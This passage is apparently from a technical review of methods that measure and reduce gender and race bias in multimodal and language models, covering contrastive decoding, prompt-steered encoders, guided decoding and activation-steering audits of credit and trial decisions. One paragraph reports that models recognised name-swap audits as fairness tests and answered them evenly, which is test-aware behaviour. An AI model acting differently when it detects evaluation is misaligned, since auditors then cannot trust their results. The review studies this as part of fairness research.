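| Difference in sentiment, VisBias | 1.74 → 0.54 | 2.40 → 0.90 | 1.66 → 0.56 | −65.75% |
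| Accuracy, MMBench | 62.89 → 62.54 | 83.93 → 81.68 | 82.56 → 82.38 | −0.93 points |
| Accuracy, MMMU | 33.33 → 36.67 | 38.67 → 40.00 | 50.00 → 49.33 | +1.33 points |

The percentages for bias are relative reductions. The race score, for example, is the average distance from equal shares, so a 48 percent reduction means that it fell from about 5.3 to 2.7 percentage points. For the word "terrorist", LLaVA-1.5 originally chose the Black face 39.2 percent of the time and the White face 12.2 percent. With CED, the shares were 28.7 and 25.4 percent, close to the 25 percent that equal treatment would give.

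General ability hardly changed. The gains on MMMU are too small to show improvement. The scores are consistent with a 150-question test, on which one model would have gained five questions, another gained two and the third lost one. The best competing method on gender bias was a prompt asking the model to explain possible biases before answering. It reduced the GenderBias-VL score by about 36 percent on average but also lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.85 points.

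Bias can also fall because the model gives a correct answer a lower probability. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gave the correct answer, "legal secretary", a probability of 93.7 percent for one gender and 77.3 percent for the other. CED changed these to 75.5 and 82.2 percent, which narrowed the gap from 16.4 to 6.6 points, mostly by lowering the higher probability. Over the whole test, however, accuracy rose in two of the three models and fell by 1.7 points in Qwen3-VL.

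Removing the gender direction from the visual representation had a much smaller effect, lowering the GenderBias-VL score by between 0.2 and 0.9 points in the same three models. One likely reason is that the model can still detect gender from cues outside the removed direction, whereas a strong enough push toward the other gender overrides those cues.

Most of the reduction came from combining the two versions. When CED used the last layer instead of searching for the layer with the greatest disagreement, it still lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 23.24 to 11.09. Raising the strength, α, from 1 to 3 lowered the score by 2.6 points, but raising α to 9 increased the score by about the same amount, perhaps because the altered version then dominated. Xiao and colleagues chose α separately for each model and dataset using a tenth of the data, so anyone using CED for a new task would need some test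 cases to choose α. LLaVA-1.5 took 7.80 seconds to generate 128 tokens with CED and 5.49 seconds without it.

### Image encoders steered by a prompt

People who can steer an image encoder toward certain content might also hope to steer it away from gender and race. Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* using SteerViT, an encoder steered by a text prompt instead of a concept direction. SteerViT adds six layers to an existing encoder, and these layers let the prompt influence the image's vectors. Given "the red car", it produces a heatmap showing where the car is and a vector that summarises the image with emphasis on the car.

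Azizi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict gender and race from the summary vectors of 30,000 faces, then tested them on about 11,000 others. The labels record how annotators perceived the people in the photographs, not how those people identify.

| Prompt | Gender, accuracy (%) | Race, seven groups, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 60.6 |
| "the face" | 94.4 | 63.9 |
| "the background" | 84.9 | 49.5 |
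| "the wall" | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| Always guessing the largest group | 52.9 | 19.0 |

Steering changes which information is most prominent in the vector but doesn't remove the rest. With the prompt "the wall", the vector still contained a good deal of information about the person. Prompting for the face made gender and race slightly easier to predict than using no prompt. When an image contained four faces, steering SteerViT toward one of them raised the accuracy of predicting that person's gender from 63 to 83 percent.

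The heatmaps show that gender and race affected where SteerViT's heat fell. A classifier alone couldn't show this, because it can find information that a model doesn't use. In grids of two men and two women, the prompt "the person" put most of the heat on a woman 15.4 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent with steering off. In grids of four women of different races, "the man" selected the Black woman 75.6 percent of the time, where chance would be 25 percent. Words for criminals selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often than words for occupations did (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 17.2).

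The effects were smaller but still present in real photographs. In photographs with both men and women, women made up 48.8 percent of the people, but the model selected a woman for "the person" 24.5 percent of the time. The difference between crime words and occupation words was 2.6 points.

The race effects come from the steering layers. The effects grew as Azizi and colleagues increased the steering strength, and the text encoder placed crime words no closer to "Black" than it placed occupation words. Giving the actual prompt to only the last two steering layers, and "the person" to the others, reproduced 93 percent of the crime effect. All seven released versions of SteerViT showed the effect to some degree, but four other models that locate objects from text did not, so it is not a general property of such models.

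Azizi and colleagues then retrained the steering layers to spread the heat evenly when a prompt gives no visual reason to choose one person, and to abstain when the prompt names something an image cannot show, such as being a criminal. Given the prompt "the man", the model now selected the Black woman 29.4 percent of the time. The difference between crime and occupation words fell from 9.2 to 1.4 points, but only from 2.6 to 1.8 points in real photographs.

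## Reading gender and race associations from steered text

To look for gender and race effects in text, Valois and colleagues compared a few answers about men and women with and without guidance, and tracked how far thousands of other answers moved along a gender contrast and a race contrast. They interpret both results as signs of bias the models learned in training.

### Six answers about men and women

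For the main samples, they chose prompts and concepts they considered likely to be sensitive to bias. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct "What men can be?" and "What women can be?", first without guidance and then with the gender contrast in each direction.

| Guidance | Answer about men | Answer about women |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fathers, sons, brothers and husbands | Mothers, wives, sisters and daughters |
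| woman − man | A numbered list: husband, father, son, friend, boyfriend or partner | A definition: a human being of the female sex, with typical body parts |
| man − woman | Fathers, family providers and caregivers, essential to the family's well-being | Leaders of nations, companies and social movements, with an Egyptian queen as an example |

As Valois and colleagues read the steered text, guidance toward "woman" seemed to strengthen the focus on family roles for men and brought out biological traits for women. Guidance toward "man" emphasised men as providers and women as leaders with high social standing.

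The answer about women leaders is the most informative of the six. The guidance pushed toward "man", and the text was still about women but turned to rulers and companies, as one would expect if the model associates leadership with men. The penalty on "woman" could also explain this answer. It would tend to suppress "mothers", "wives", "sisters" and "daughters", since they all refer to women, and an answer without family roles has to be about something else, such as public life. Guiding toward man.n.01 alone, and separately away from woman.n.01 alone, would show which half of the contrast led to the answer about leaders.

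The biological answer may be largely due to the decoding rule, which favours openings that lead to words like "female", such as "A human being of the". Once the model has started such a definition, anatomy is a natural way to continue it, whatever the model associates with women in other contexts.

The evidence on men and family roles is weaker. The unguided answer already lists only family roles, so guidance could hardly strengthen that focus. The guided list adds "friend", which makes it slightly less about family. The answer guided toward "man" also includes both caregiving and providing, and caregiving doesn't fit the stereotype.

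The shorter completions in the paper's appendix are just as mixed. Guided toward man.n.01, Gemma 2 9B completed "men are" with "the most important part in a woman's existence". Guided toward woman.n.01, it completed "women are" with "the most important part in the world". The similar wording makes it harder to read the first completion as a stereotype. That completion also mentions a woman despite the guidance toward "man", but neither run used a contrast, which would have penalised the other gender. Llama 3.1 8B, guided toward woman.n.01, called children "a gift" and then mentioned childless women's risk of breast cancer. Guided toward man.n.01, it wrote that kids need school to have the best future.

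A single early token can also account for much of the difference between two answers. The unguided answer about women begins "Women can", and the one guided toward "man" begins "Women have". After "have", the model can naturally continue with "been leaders" but no longer with a list of family roles. The decoding rule involves no randomness, so each prompt gives only one answer for a given contrast and k. Repeating the run therefore cannot show whether the answer mentioned leaders only because of that one token, but rewording the question could.

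Every token in these samples was among the model's k most probable continuations, so "leaders" was a word it could readily apply to women in that context. The samples can therefore suggest which attributes the model associates with gender words, for researchers to then test properly.

Steered text cannot show how often the model makes the same connection without guidance. Suppose that guidance replaced the model's first choice at ten points in an answer, each time with a token one fifth as probable. Together, those ten tokens would be about one ten-millionth as probable as the model's first choices. To estimate the frequency, one would generate many unguided answers with random sampling and count those that mention leadership. If none of 300 did, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent.

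### The drift toward "man" and "white"

For the quantitative study, Valois and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 70B compressed to 4 bits per weight. They collected at least 1,000 prompts in each of the eight languages the model supports and generated answers at three levels of guidance. As the model generated each answer, they measured the answer's projection on two contrasts, woman.n.01 − man.n.01 and black.n.01 − white.n.01.

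All the projections started near zero. Without guidance, the gender projection moved toward "man" and the race projection toward "white". With k = 3, the gender projection stayed around zero. The race projection was easier to move, and k = 2 was enough to turn it toward "black".

Valois and colleagues conclude that the unguided drift indicates bias and that guidance can remedy it. They tested only these two contrasts because of limited resources, but they expect similar results for related concepts.

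Their interpretation is plausible, because much of the text that models learn from mentions men more often than women, and often mentions race only when a person isn't white. A model that learned these patterns might well drift in the directions they found. But there are only two contrasts, and if each had drifted in an arbitrary direction for reasons unrelated to society, both would still have gone the expected way one time in four. The change under guidance adds little evidence, because the decoder selects tokens using the same projection that the study then measures.

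### Hindi, Thai and the other six languages

At k = 2, guidance affected the 70B model's answers clearly more in Hindi and Thai than in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Valois and colleagues suggest that the model treats Hindi and Thai, the only non-European languages in the set, differently. In English, the race projection stayed close to zero, which they think may reflect more careful fine-tuning.

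The appendix includes a second comparison, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The average effect of guidance was similar in most languages, but in Hindi and Thai the effect varied more from answer to answer. The paper attributes this to the model's limited ability in these languages.

The effect of guidance can vary more in one language than in another without being larger on average. Suppose guidance shifts three answers in one language by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and three in another by −2, 1 and 4. The average shift is 1 in both. Two of the answers in the second language move further than any in the first, but one of those two moves away from the concept. It would be misleading to call the second language more open to guidance without saying whether that means a larger spread or a larger average.

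Spread alone probably doesn't explain the result for the 70B model. With 1,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 3, the average would be uncertain by only about 0.1. The two models may respond differently, or the two plots may emphasise different things. The appendix rescales the averages for visibility, so they are better evidence of how the effect grows with k than of its size. Reporting the unscaled mean and standard deviation for both models would show which explanation is right.

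Even a real difference between the languages could come from the prompts rather than from gender or race associations. Most prompts were questions from the Aya dataset, but Valois and colleagues added questions from MLQA for Hindi, from XQuAD for German and Thai, and from an Italian version of SQuAD. These additional datasets test reading comprehension, and their questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer. Without the passage, some questions would be hard to answer, and the answers might be more erratic. The source of the prompts can't fully explain the Thai results, though, since German also had prompts from XQuAD and behaved like the other European languages.

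Hindi and Thai are also the only two of the eight languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. If the tokenizer splits their words into more pieces, the decoder makes more guided choices per word, and the same number of tokens covers less text. The shortlists may also contain more varied candidates. Doubling the spread of the candidates' scores would double the average push at each step. Guidance toward any concept, including "furniture", would then work better in Hindi and Thai.

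Grammar could also explain the gender contrast, but not the race contrast. In Hindi, the verb form in "I can" depends on the speaker's gender, and Thai speakers often end polite sentences with a particle that depends on theirs. A chatbot answering in these languages can therefore often switch between masculine and feminine forms without changing what it says about anyone else. Counting those forms in the guided answers would show how much of the effect they account for.

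### What else could cause the drift

A negative projection on woman − man means "closer to man" only if a gender-neutral text would score zero. Let h̄ be the average hidden state over all kinds of text, and let s be the contrast direction. Leaving out the whitening matrix M and using a frame of width one, the projection of a hidden state h splits into two parts:

s·h = s·h̄ + s·(h − h̄).

The first part is the same for every text, and it can be large. If h̄ has a length of 100, its projection onto a random unit direction in the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B is typically about 1.1 in size, and is as likely to be negative as positive. If the difference between texts about women and texts about men is of a similar size, the sign of a text's projection is a poor indicator of gender. Cyberey and colleagues had to correct for such an offset when they applied their gender direction to a new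 kind of text.

The problem remains even though the answers start near zero. The first measurement comes at the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, and the later ones come mid-sentence. The average hidden state may differ between these positions. The length of the hidden states may also change, and because the projection is unnormalised, longer hidden states turn a small offset into a larger one.

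Word frequency can also produce an offset. When both words are single tokens, the projection on u(woman) − u(man) is the logarithm of the odds of "woman" over "man". After "The capital of France is", neither word is likely, but the model still assigns each a tiny probability. If "man" gets three times the probability of "woman" because it is more common, the projection is −1.10. A text that never mentions a person could therefore lean toward "man" throughout. With M in the formula, the projection no longer exactly equals this logarithm. Whitening reduces the influence of word frequency but may not remove it for gender.

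*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini and Fernandez Slezak, 2023) found a similar problem in older word vectors. It tested common measures of gender bias on vectors from two methods, skip-gram and GloVe. Frequent words tended to score as male with both methods, and rare words tended to score as female with GloVe. The researchers then shuffled the words in the training text at random, which destroys any real association between, say, "engineer" and "he". The pattern remained, so it came from the measures. An alternative measure based on how often words occur together showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. These results show why a gender measure needs a control with no gender association to find. They concern one fixed vector per word, though, so hidden states in Llama may not behave the same way.

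The topics of the prompts also matter. General-knowledge questions are often about historical figures, most of whom are men, and an answer about Napoleon should use "he". So the drift might come from the choice of questions, even if the model answers each one correctly.

The race contrast has a further problem, because it probably compares a colour with a group of people. Most answers to general-knowledge questions mention people more often than colours, which could explain the drift toward "white". The reversal at k = 2 could partly reflect a shift toward colour words.

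Each of these explanations predicts something different, and most of the controls need only new projections of answers that already exist.

| Possible cause of the drift | Control | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Zero is in the wrong place | Project the same answers onto several hundred unrelated contrasts, such as bread − cheese | Many of them drift as far as woman − man |
| Word frequency | Use unrelated pairs in which one word is as much commoner as "man" is than "woman" | They drift toward the commoner word |
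| Topic | Use prompts that leave gender open, or equal numbers about men and women | The drift shrinks or disappears |
| Colour against people | Project onto colour − person, and onto a contrast between two groups of people | The first drifts away from "colour", and the second hardly drifts |
| Learned association | Apply all of the above, and count gendered words separately | The drift remains, and the word counts agree with it |

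The unrelated contrasts are the most useful control, and Valois and colleagues' WordNet frames would supply plenty of them. Each contrast should match woman − man in width, length under M, and approximate word frequency. If 400 out of 1,000 contrasts drift further than woman − man, the gender drift is unremarkable. If only five do, the position of zero probably doesn't explain the drift, though topic still could.

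### Measuring a difference instead of a drift

Subtracting the average projection of all the model's answers would remove the offset, but it would also set the average drift to zero by definition. A better reference is a set of texts that are identical except that half are about a woman and half are about a man.

Suppose texts about women have an average projection of −0.2 and texts about men have an average of −1.0, so the midpoint is −0.6. Unguided answers with an average of −0.5 would then lean slightly toward women, even though their projection is negative. If guidance raised the average to 0, the answers would be further toward "woman" than texts explicitly about women. The guidance would seem to have removed a male bias when it had added a female one.

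*Guilt by Association* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing each prompt that mentions a concept stereotypically associated with a gender with a matched control that does not. It defines bias as the change in the model's gender predictions between the two. For whole answers, it uses keywords to sort responses into female, male and neutral, then subtracts the rate of stereotyped responses to the control from the rate for the concept prompt. Refusals and answers such as "a person" count as neutral.

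The second measure uses the next-token probabilities. If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.10 and "he" 0.30 after the control prompt, the log-odds of "she" are −1.10. If the probabilities after the concept prompt are 0.15 and 0.25, the log-odds are −0.51. The model prefers "he" both times, but the concept has moved it 0.59 toward "she". For a single pair of pronouns, this shift equals

(u(she) − u(he))·(h(concept) − h(control)).

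The difference is still a projection on a gender direction, but any constant offset cancels, including one due to the frequency of the two pronouns. Valois and colleagues could do the same with their contrast frames by giving the model pairs of prompts and subtracting one projection from the other.

This also comes closer to what researchers usually mean by bias. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) defines gender bias as a difference in predictions arising from differences in how the model represents femininity and masculinity. Drift in the average of all answers does not measure that difference in predictions.

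### A projection of zero is not the same as a fair text

*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) recounts that researchers in 2016 combined differences such as she − he and woman − man into one gender direction in word2vec, then measured each word's bias by its projection onto that direction. Critics objected in 2020 that information about gender is spread over hundreds of directions. They proposed training a classifier to predict gender, removing the direction it uses, and repeating this with new classifiers. Similarly, a text could have zero projection onto woman − man even though its hidden states differ by gender along many other directions.

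An average projection of zero can also result from opposite stereotypes that cancel out. Suppose a model makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, with projections of +1 and −1. If half the answers are about nurses and half about engineers, the average is zero, as it would be if the model ignored occupation. Comparing the projections within each occupation would distinguish the two cases. Valois and colleagues follow the projection over the course of generation, which cannot distinguish them.

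Testing whether guidance remedies bias therefore requires an independent measure, and even an improvement on that measure may have nothing to do with the concept. *CogBias* (2026) compared learned steering directions for cognitive biases with 100 random directions of the same length, using 50 test questions for each family of biases. The learned and random directions had statistically indistinguishable effects in all eight combinations of direction and model. In the combination with the largest difference, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.116 and the random ones by 0.087, or three quarters as much. With so few questions, the test could have missed a modest advantage for the learned directions. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from disturbing the model, regardless of the direction used.

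*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) shows that whether steering outperforms random directions can depend on the kind of bias. For stereotypes about age, steering lowered the rate of stereotyped answers by 3 percentage points, while random directions of the same length left it almost unchanged. For religion, steering did no better than random directions, and the paper says that without this comparison it would have reported an effect that wasn't there. It also tracked how often the model chose "unknown", because steering can reduce stereotyped answers just by making that choice more common. Guided decoding needs the same precautions, since a text might score closer to zero just by not mentioning people.

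Some texts shouldn't score zero. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* notes that whether a difference in predictions is harmful depends on the context. An accurate biography of Napoleon will lean toward "man", and guidance that cancels this lean can only make the biography less accurate or add women who have no part in the story. But if a story about an unnamed surgeon leans strongly toward "man", that would be a reason to check whether the model writes about surgeons as women when the prompt allows it.

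## Testing whether a decision depends on gender or race

A decision with a fixed set of answers is easier to test for bias than free text. If a model classifies loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, one can change an applicant's gender, keep everything else the same, and compare the probability of "bad" before and after the change.

Most auditors make this change in the input, often by swapping the applicant's name. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models this way, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same ranking, though the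 data could not establish that the two effects differed in size.

Input tests can miss bias if models recognise them as tests. When four applications differed only in the name, the models always ranked them as equal. When asked openly what such requests were for, the models described a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also disguised the comparison by including applications of varying quality. The models then mentioned such a test only 2 percent of the time, and there was still no significant difference between groups. But names are a weak signal of gender and race, and a model unaffected by them might still be affected by text that conveys gender or race more strongly.

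Activation steering can make the change inside the model instead. Cyberey and colleagues used it for an audit, with concept directions they extracted by weighted mean difference.

### From a credit file to a slope

For gender and credit, the audit works like this:

1. Set the gender line in the applicant's file to "unknown".
2. Run the model on the file. At the chosen layer, measure how far each hidden state h lies from h₀, the average for neutral texts, along the gender direction d, which has length one: ρ = (h − h₀)·d.
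3. Subtract ρd, which moves the hidden state to the neutral point on the gender direction.
4. Add λkd, where λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2 and k is a fixed scale.
5. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and record the probability of "bad" relative to "good".
6. Fit a straight line to the probabilities against λ. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

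Steps 3 and 4 together replace h with

h′ = h − ρd + λkd.

The scale k comes from held-out texts in the dataset that supplied the direction. It is the range of their projections divided by the range of their disparity scores, where a disparity score is the probability of answers such as "female" minus that of answers such as "male". For example, if strongly female texts have a projection of 6 and a disparity score of 0.9, and strongly male texts have −3 and −0.9, then k = 9/1.8 = 5, and raising λ by 1 moves a hidden state five units along d.

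Suppose the probability of "bad" is 0.40 at λ = −1, 0.42 at λ = 0 and 0.46 at λ = 1. The best-fitting line through these three evenly spaced points has a slope of (0.46 − 0.40)/2 = 0.03, so the probability rises by 3 percentage points on average for each unit of λ toward "female".

The middle value doesn't affect this slope. If it were 0.40, the slope would still be 0.03, even though steering toward "male" would have no effect. Probabilities of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.46 would give a slope of zero, even though steering in either direction would raise the probability. The audit also averages over applicants, so opposite effects on different people can cancel. An auditor should therefore look at the whole curve and the spread between applicants before concluding that a decision doesn't depend on gender.

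The acceptable slope depends on the concept and the task. Gender should have almost no effect on a credit decision, but grades should affect an admissions decision.

### Trials, loans, admissions and diagnoses

Cyberey and colleagues compared their audit with ordinary input tests on four simulated tasks.

| Task | What the model reads | What it decides | What the input test varies |
|---|---|---|---|
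| Trial | A defendant's statement, the only evidence | Conviction or acquittal; a life or death sentence | African American or white mainstream English |
| Credit | One of 1,000 profiles of German bank customers | Good or bad credit risk | The gender line |
| Admission | Grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name | Whether to admit the applicant | The first name |
| Diagnosis | A medical exam question about a patient | One of four answers | The patient's gender or ethnicity |

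The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, along with models adapted to law (Saul-7B), finance and medicine. The gender direction again came from gendered sentences generated by ChatGPT. The race direction came from tweets and instructions in the two varieties of English, so it may also reflect features such as informality.

In Llama 3.1, changing the gender line altered the predicted rate of bad credit by less than 1 percentage point, while steering changed it by about 5 points per unit of λ, with men rated as worse risks. Saul-7B's conviction rate differed by less than 3 points between the two dialects, but steering toward "Black" raised it by about 20 points per unit of λ. On admissions and diagnoses, most models showed differences of less than 1 point with either method, which is some evidence that steering doesn't produce large effects on every task.

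However, a slope and a group difference are in different units. The input test compares two versions of a file, while the slope gives the change per unit of λ. If the effect is linear, Llama 3.1's slope of 5 points means a difference of about 10 points between λ = −1 and λ = 1.

Input tests can also show a larger effect than steering does. When the admissions files stated race as well as giving a name, Qwen2.5 favoured Black applicants by 3.18 points, while its steering slope was 0.88.

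### Race in the text, in the prompt and in the vector

Cyberey and colleagues repeated the trial task with a second race vector, which came from texts in which people wrote from the perspective of their own racial identity and of another. They also ran a second input test, in which the prompt stated the defendant's race. The table gives the results for convictions in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants or under steering toward "Black".

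| Model | Dialect varied | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector | Cosine between the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 | 0.84 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 | 0.58 |

On this task, the two vectors give slopes of the same sign in every model, and their cosines are far higher than those of random directions in thousands of dimensions. But Saul-7B's slope is 19.66 with one vector and 4.62 with the other, which the researchers attribute to the vectors' different layers and scales. An auditor who allowed slopes of up to 10 points would fail the model with the first vector and pass it with the second. For race in admissions, Llama 3.1's two slopes differ in sign (−0.15 and 0.25), though both are close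 to zero.

All four models convicted less often when the prompt said the defendant was Black. They may have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race, in which case the test measures that caution as well as any effect of race. The two input tests may also conflict because the models often associated a dialect sentence with a different group from the one on its label, as Cyberey and colleagues suggest.

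Steering with the dialect vector raised the conviction rate, but in three of the four models a statement in African American English lowered it. If the vector captures how dialect influences a verdict, the statement should raise the rate too. These decreases were only 0.3 to 1.9 points, so they may be due to chance or to something else in the wording. Still, the trial results provide little support for interpreting the steering slope as the effect of a defendant's race.

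### Checking against names and other variables

The credit task provides better support. Cyberey and colleagues replaced the gender line in the profiles with first names and used American birth records to calculate the share of people with each name who were female. When they asked the models for the gender of each name, the projection on the gender vector correlated with the female share at 0.70 to 0.82. Feminine names also led all four models to predict bad credit less often, which agrees with the steering results.

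The table gives the gender results in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that women received fewer predictions of bad credit.

| Model | Gender line | Steering | Most strongly gendered names | All names about 90% or more one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
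| Finance Llama 3 8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

In the most striking case, the finance model's gender line suggested a bias against women, but steering and names both suggested the opposite. In Llama 3.1, the most strongly gendered names revealed a difference that was barely visible in the gender line.

Gender may not explain all of that difference. In three of the models, the difference shrank by about two thirds or more when the researchers included names that were only 90 percent male or female. These names are still strongly gendered, so one would expect a much smaller drop. American records list even "Mary" and "James" for both sexes, so names listed for only one tend to be less common. The models may have responded partly to how rare or foreign the names seemed.

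Another check asks whether steering disturbs the rest of the decision. The first-order Sobol index of a variable, such as credit history, is the share of the variation in the model's output that the variable explains by itself:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

In Llama 3.1, the index for credit history was 0.33 without gender or names, 0.34 with steering and 0.37 with names. Across all models, steering changed the indices of the five most important variables by at most 0.01. The gender line changed them by up to 0.02 and names by up to 0.07.

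So steering leaves the relative importance of the other variables almost unchanged. But the index doesn't change if steering shifts everyone equally. If steering added 10 percentage points to every applicant's probability of bad credit, the variances would stay the same, and so would the indices. So a vector that mostly represented "bad credit" could pass this check.

Cyberey and colleagues report no control with random directions. Such a control would show how large a slope can arise without any connection to gender, and would take 11 runs per applicant for each direction.

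### Hidden dependence or an artificial effect

When steering changes a decision and the gender line doesn't, the model may depend on gender in a way that the line fails to trigger. Or steering may have created an effect that ordinary files never produce. A simple approximation helps to tell these apart. Let λ_w and λ_m be the positions on the λ scale of the hidden states for a woman's file and an otherwise identical man's file. If the decision responds linearly, the part of the difference that comes through the gender direction is

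difference ≈ slope × (λ_w − λ_m).

Llama 3.1's slope is −5.11 points per unit of λ, and the gender line made a difference of −0.69 points. These numbers would be consistent if the two versions of a file were only 0.135 apart on the λ scale. The model would then be sensitive to the gender direction, but a single word in a long financial profile would barely move it along that direction. Stronger cues could move it further, which fits the result for names. Measuring the projections of both versions of each file onto the gender direction would test this.

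The approximation can't explain the finance model's result in the same way. The slope is negative, so if "female" in the gender line moves the hidden state toward the female end at all, the difference should be negative too. It was positive, so something other than movement along this direction must have had a larger, opposite effect.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found an even sharper contrast between changing the input and steering. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. Approval rates were equal, but the average difference between the two groups' hidden states grew through most of the network. Adding this difference to the hidden states at sensitive layers could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. In Gemma, moving white applicants'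 hidden states toward the Black average had a much larger effect than the reverse, while Qwen2.5 14B showed the opposite asymmetry. The slope of a single line would obscure this kind of asymmetry.

The steering, however, used up to 40 times the average difference, whereas actually changing the name moves the hidden state by about one such difference. If a push of 40 differences changes the log-odds of approval by 4, and the effect is proportional, changing the name shifts them by only 0.1, which would move a probability of 50 percent to about 52.5 percent. Strong steering can therefore completely reverse a decision even when changing the name has almost no effect.

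Cyberey and colleagues avoid such extremes by limiting λ to the range they observed in real texts. Their steering is still artificial because it applies the same gender value at every token position. This gives the file a strong gender signal even at words such as "savings account", whereas a real file mentions gender on one line.

### How steering can reach the right answer by the wrong route

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly general assumptions, steering almost surely produces a hidden state that no prompt can exactly reproduce. This alone doesn't invalidate an audit, because the steered state could be extremely close to a natural one and lead to the same computation. A problem arises if the later layers respond to the steered state in a way that they never respond to real text.

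Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small example of this. A hidden state (a, b, c, d) feeds into three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d).

The network answers A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural states. Steering from B to A adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

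| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering works in both cases, but in the first it works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. Anyone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that steering had activated the network's normal route to A. Grant and colleagues also found that common interventions on real models, including mean-difference vectors, shift hidden states away from their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless if the unusual part of the state doesn't affect later layers.

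In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) investigated how often the harmful kind occurs. They added artificial pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but interventions could activate them. In one task, an intervention had to make the model continue "The king from Paris said that" with "she" instead of "he".

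Successes that relied on an artificial pathway were easier to detect by limiting the later units to the range of activity they show in natural runs with the same answer, and then seeing how much of the decision remained. Measuring how far a steered state lay from natural ones did not reveal them. On the gender task, these successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were, by two common measures of distance.

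When Liu and Chen applied this check to the unmodified models, at most 0.2 percent of successful mean-difference interventions depended heavily on activity outside the natural range, even with shifts of up to five times the average difference. This makes a crude version of the "artificial effect" explanation less likely for simple pronoun choices. But in models with artificial pathways, some interventions succeeded through the wrong route while every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. The check detected at most 2.6 percent of these cases. Nobody has applied it to the credit or trial tasks.

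How a direction is obtained also matters. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to change the pronoun, 81 to 100 percent of its successes relied on the artificial pathways, assuming these were of the kinds that the check detects well. A direction built from averages, as in the credit audit, has less opportunity to rely on them because nobody optimised it to change the decision.

Another option is to keep the steered hidden states closer to those the model produces naturally. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a curve through a model's hidden states for ordered concepts such as the days of the week. Steering along the curve kept the outputs close to the model's ordinary behaviour, while steering in a straight line did not. Auditors could do something similar by using only hidden states from real files that lie between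 clearly male and clearly female ones.

### Different vectors with the same slope

Even if steering follows a natural route, the slope can't show which concept caused it. At the last layer, adding a vector v changes the log-odds of "bad" against "good" by

(u(bad) − u(good))·v.

Any two vectors with the same inner product with u(bad) − u(good) have the same effect on the decision. For example, suppose u(bad) − u(good) is (1, 0), the gender vector is (1, 2), and the unemployment vector is (1, −2). Both vectors raise the log-odds by 1, although their cosine is −0.6. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, adding any vector from a 4,095-dimensional subspace to v leaves its effect on this decision unchanged. At earlier layers, the same argument holds approximately for small shifts, with the Jacobian replacing the last step.

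Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different steering vectors are indistinguishable even from the model's full output. If J is the Jacobian from the hidden state to the logits, then adding any v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to a steering vector leaves the logits unchanged to first order. They tested this on five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding random vectors orthogonal to the steering vector changed classifiers' ratings of the text very little.

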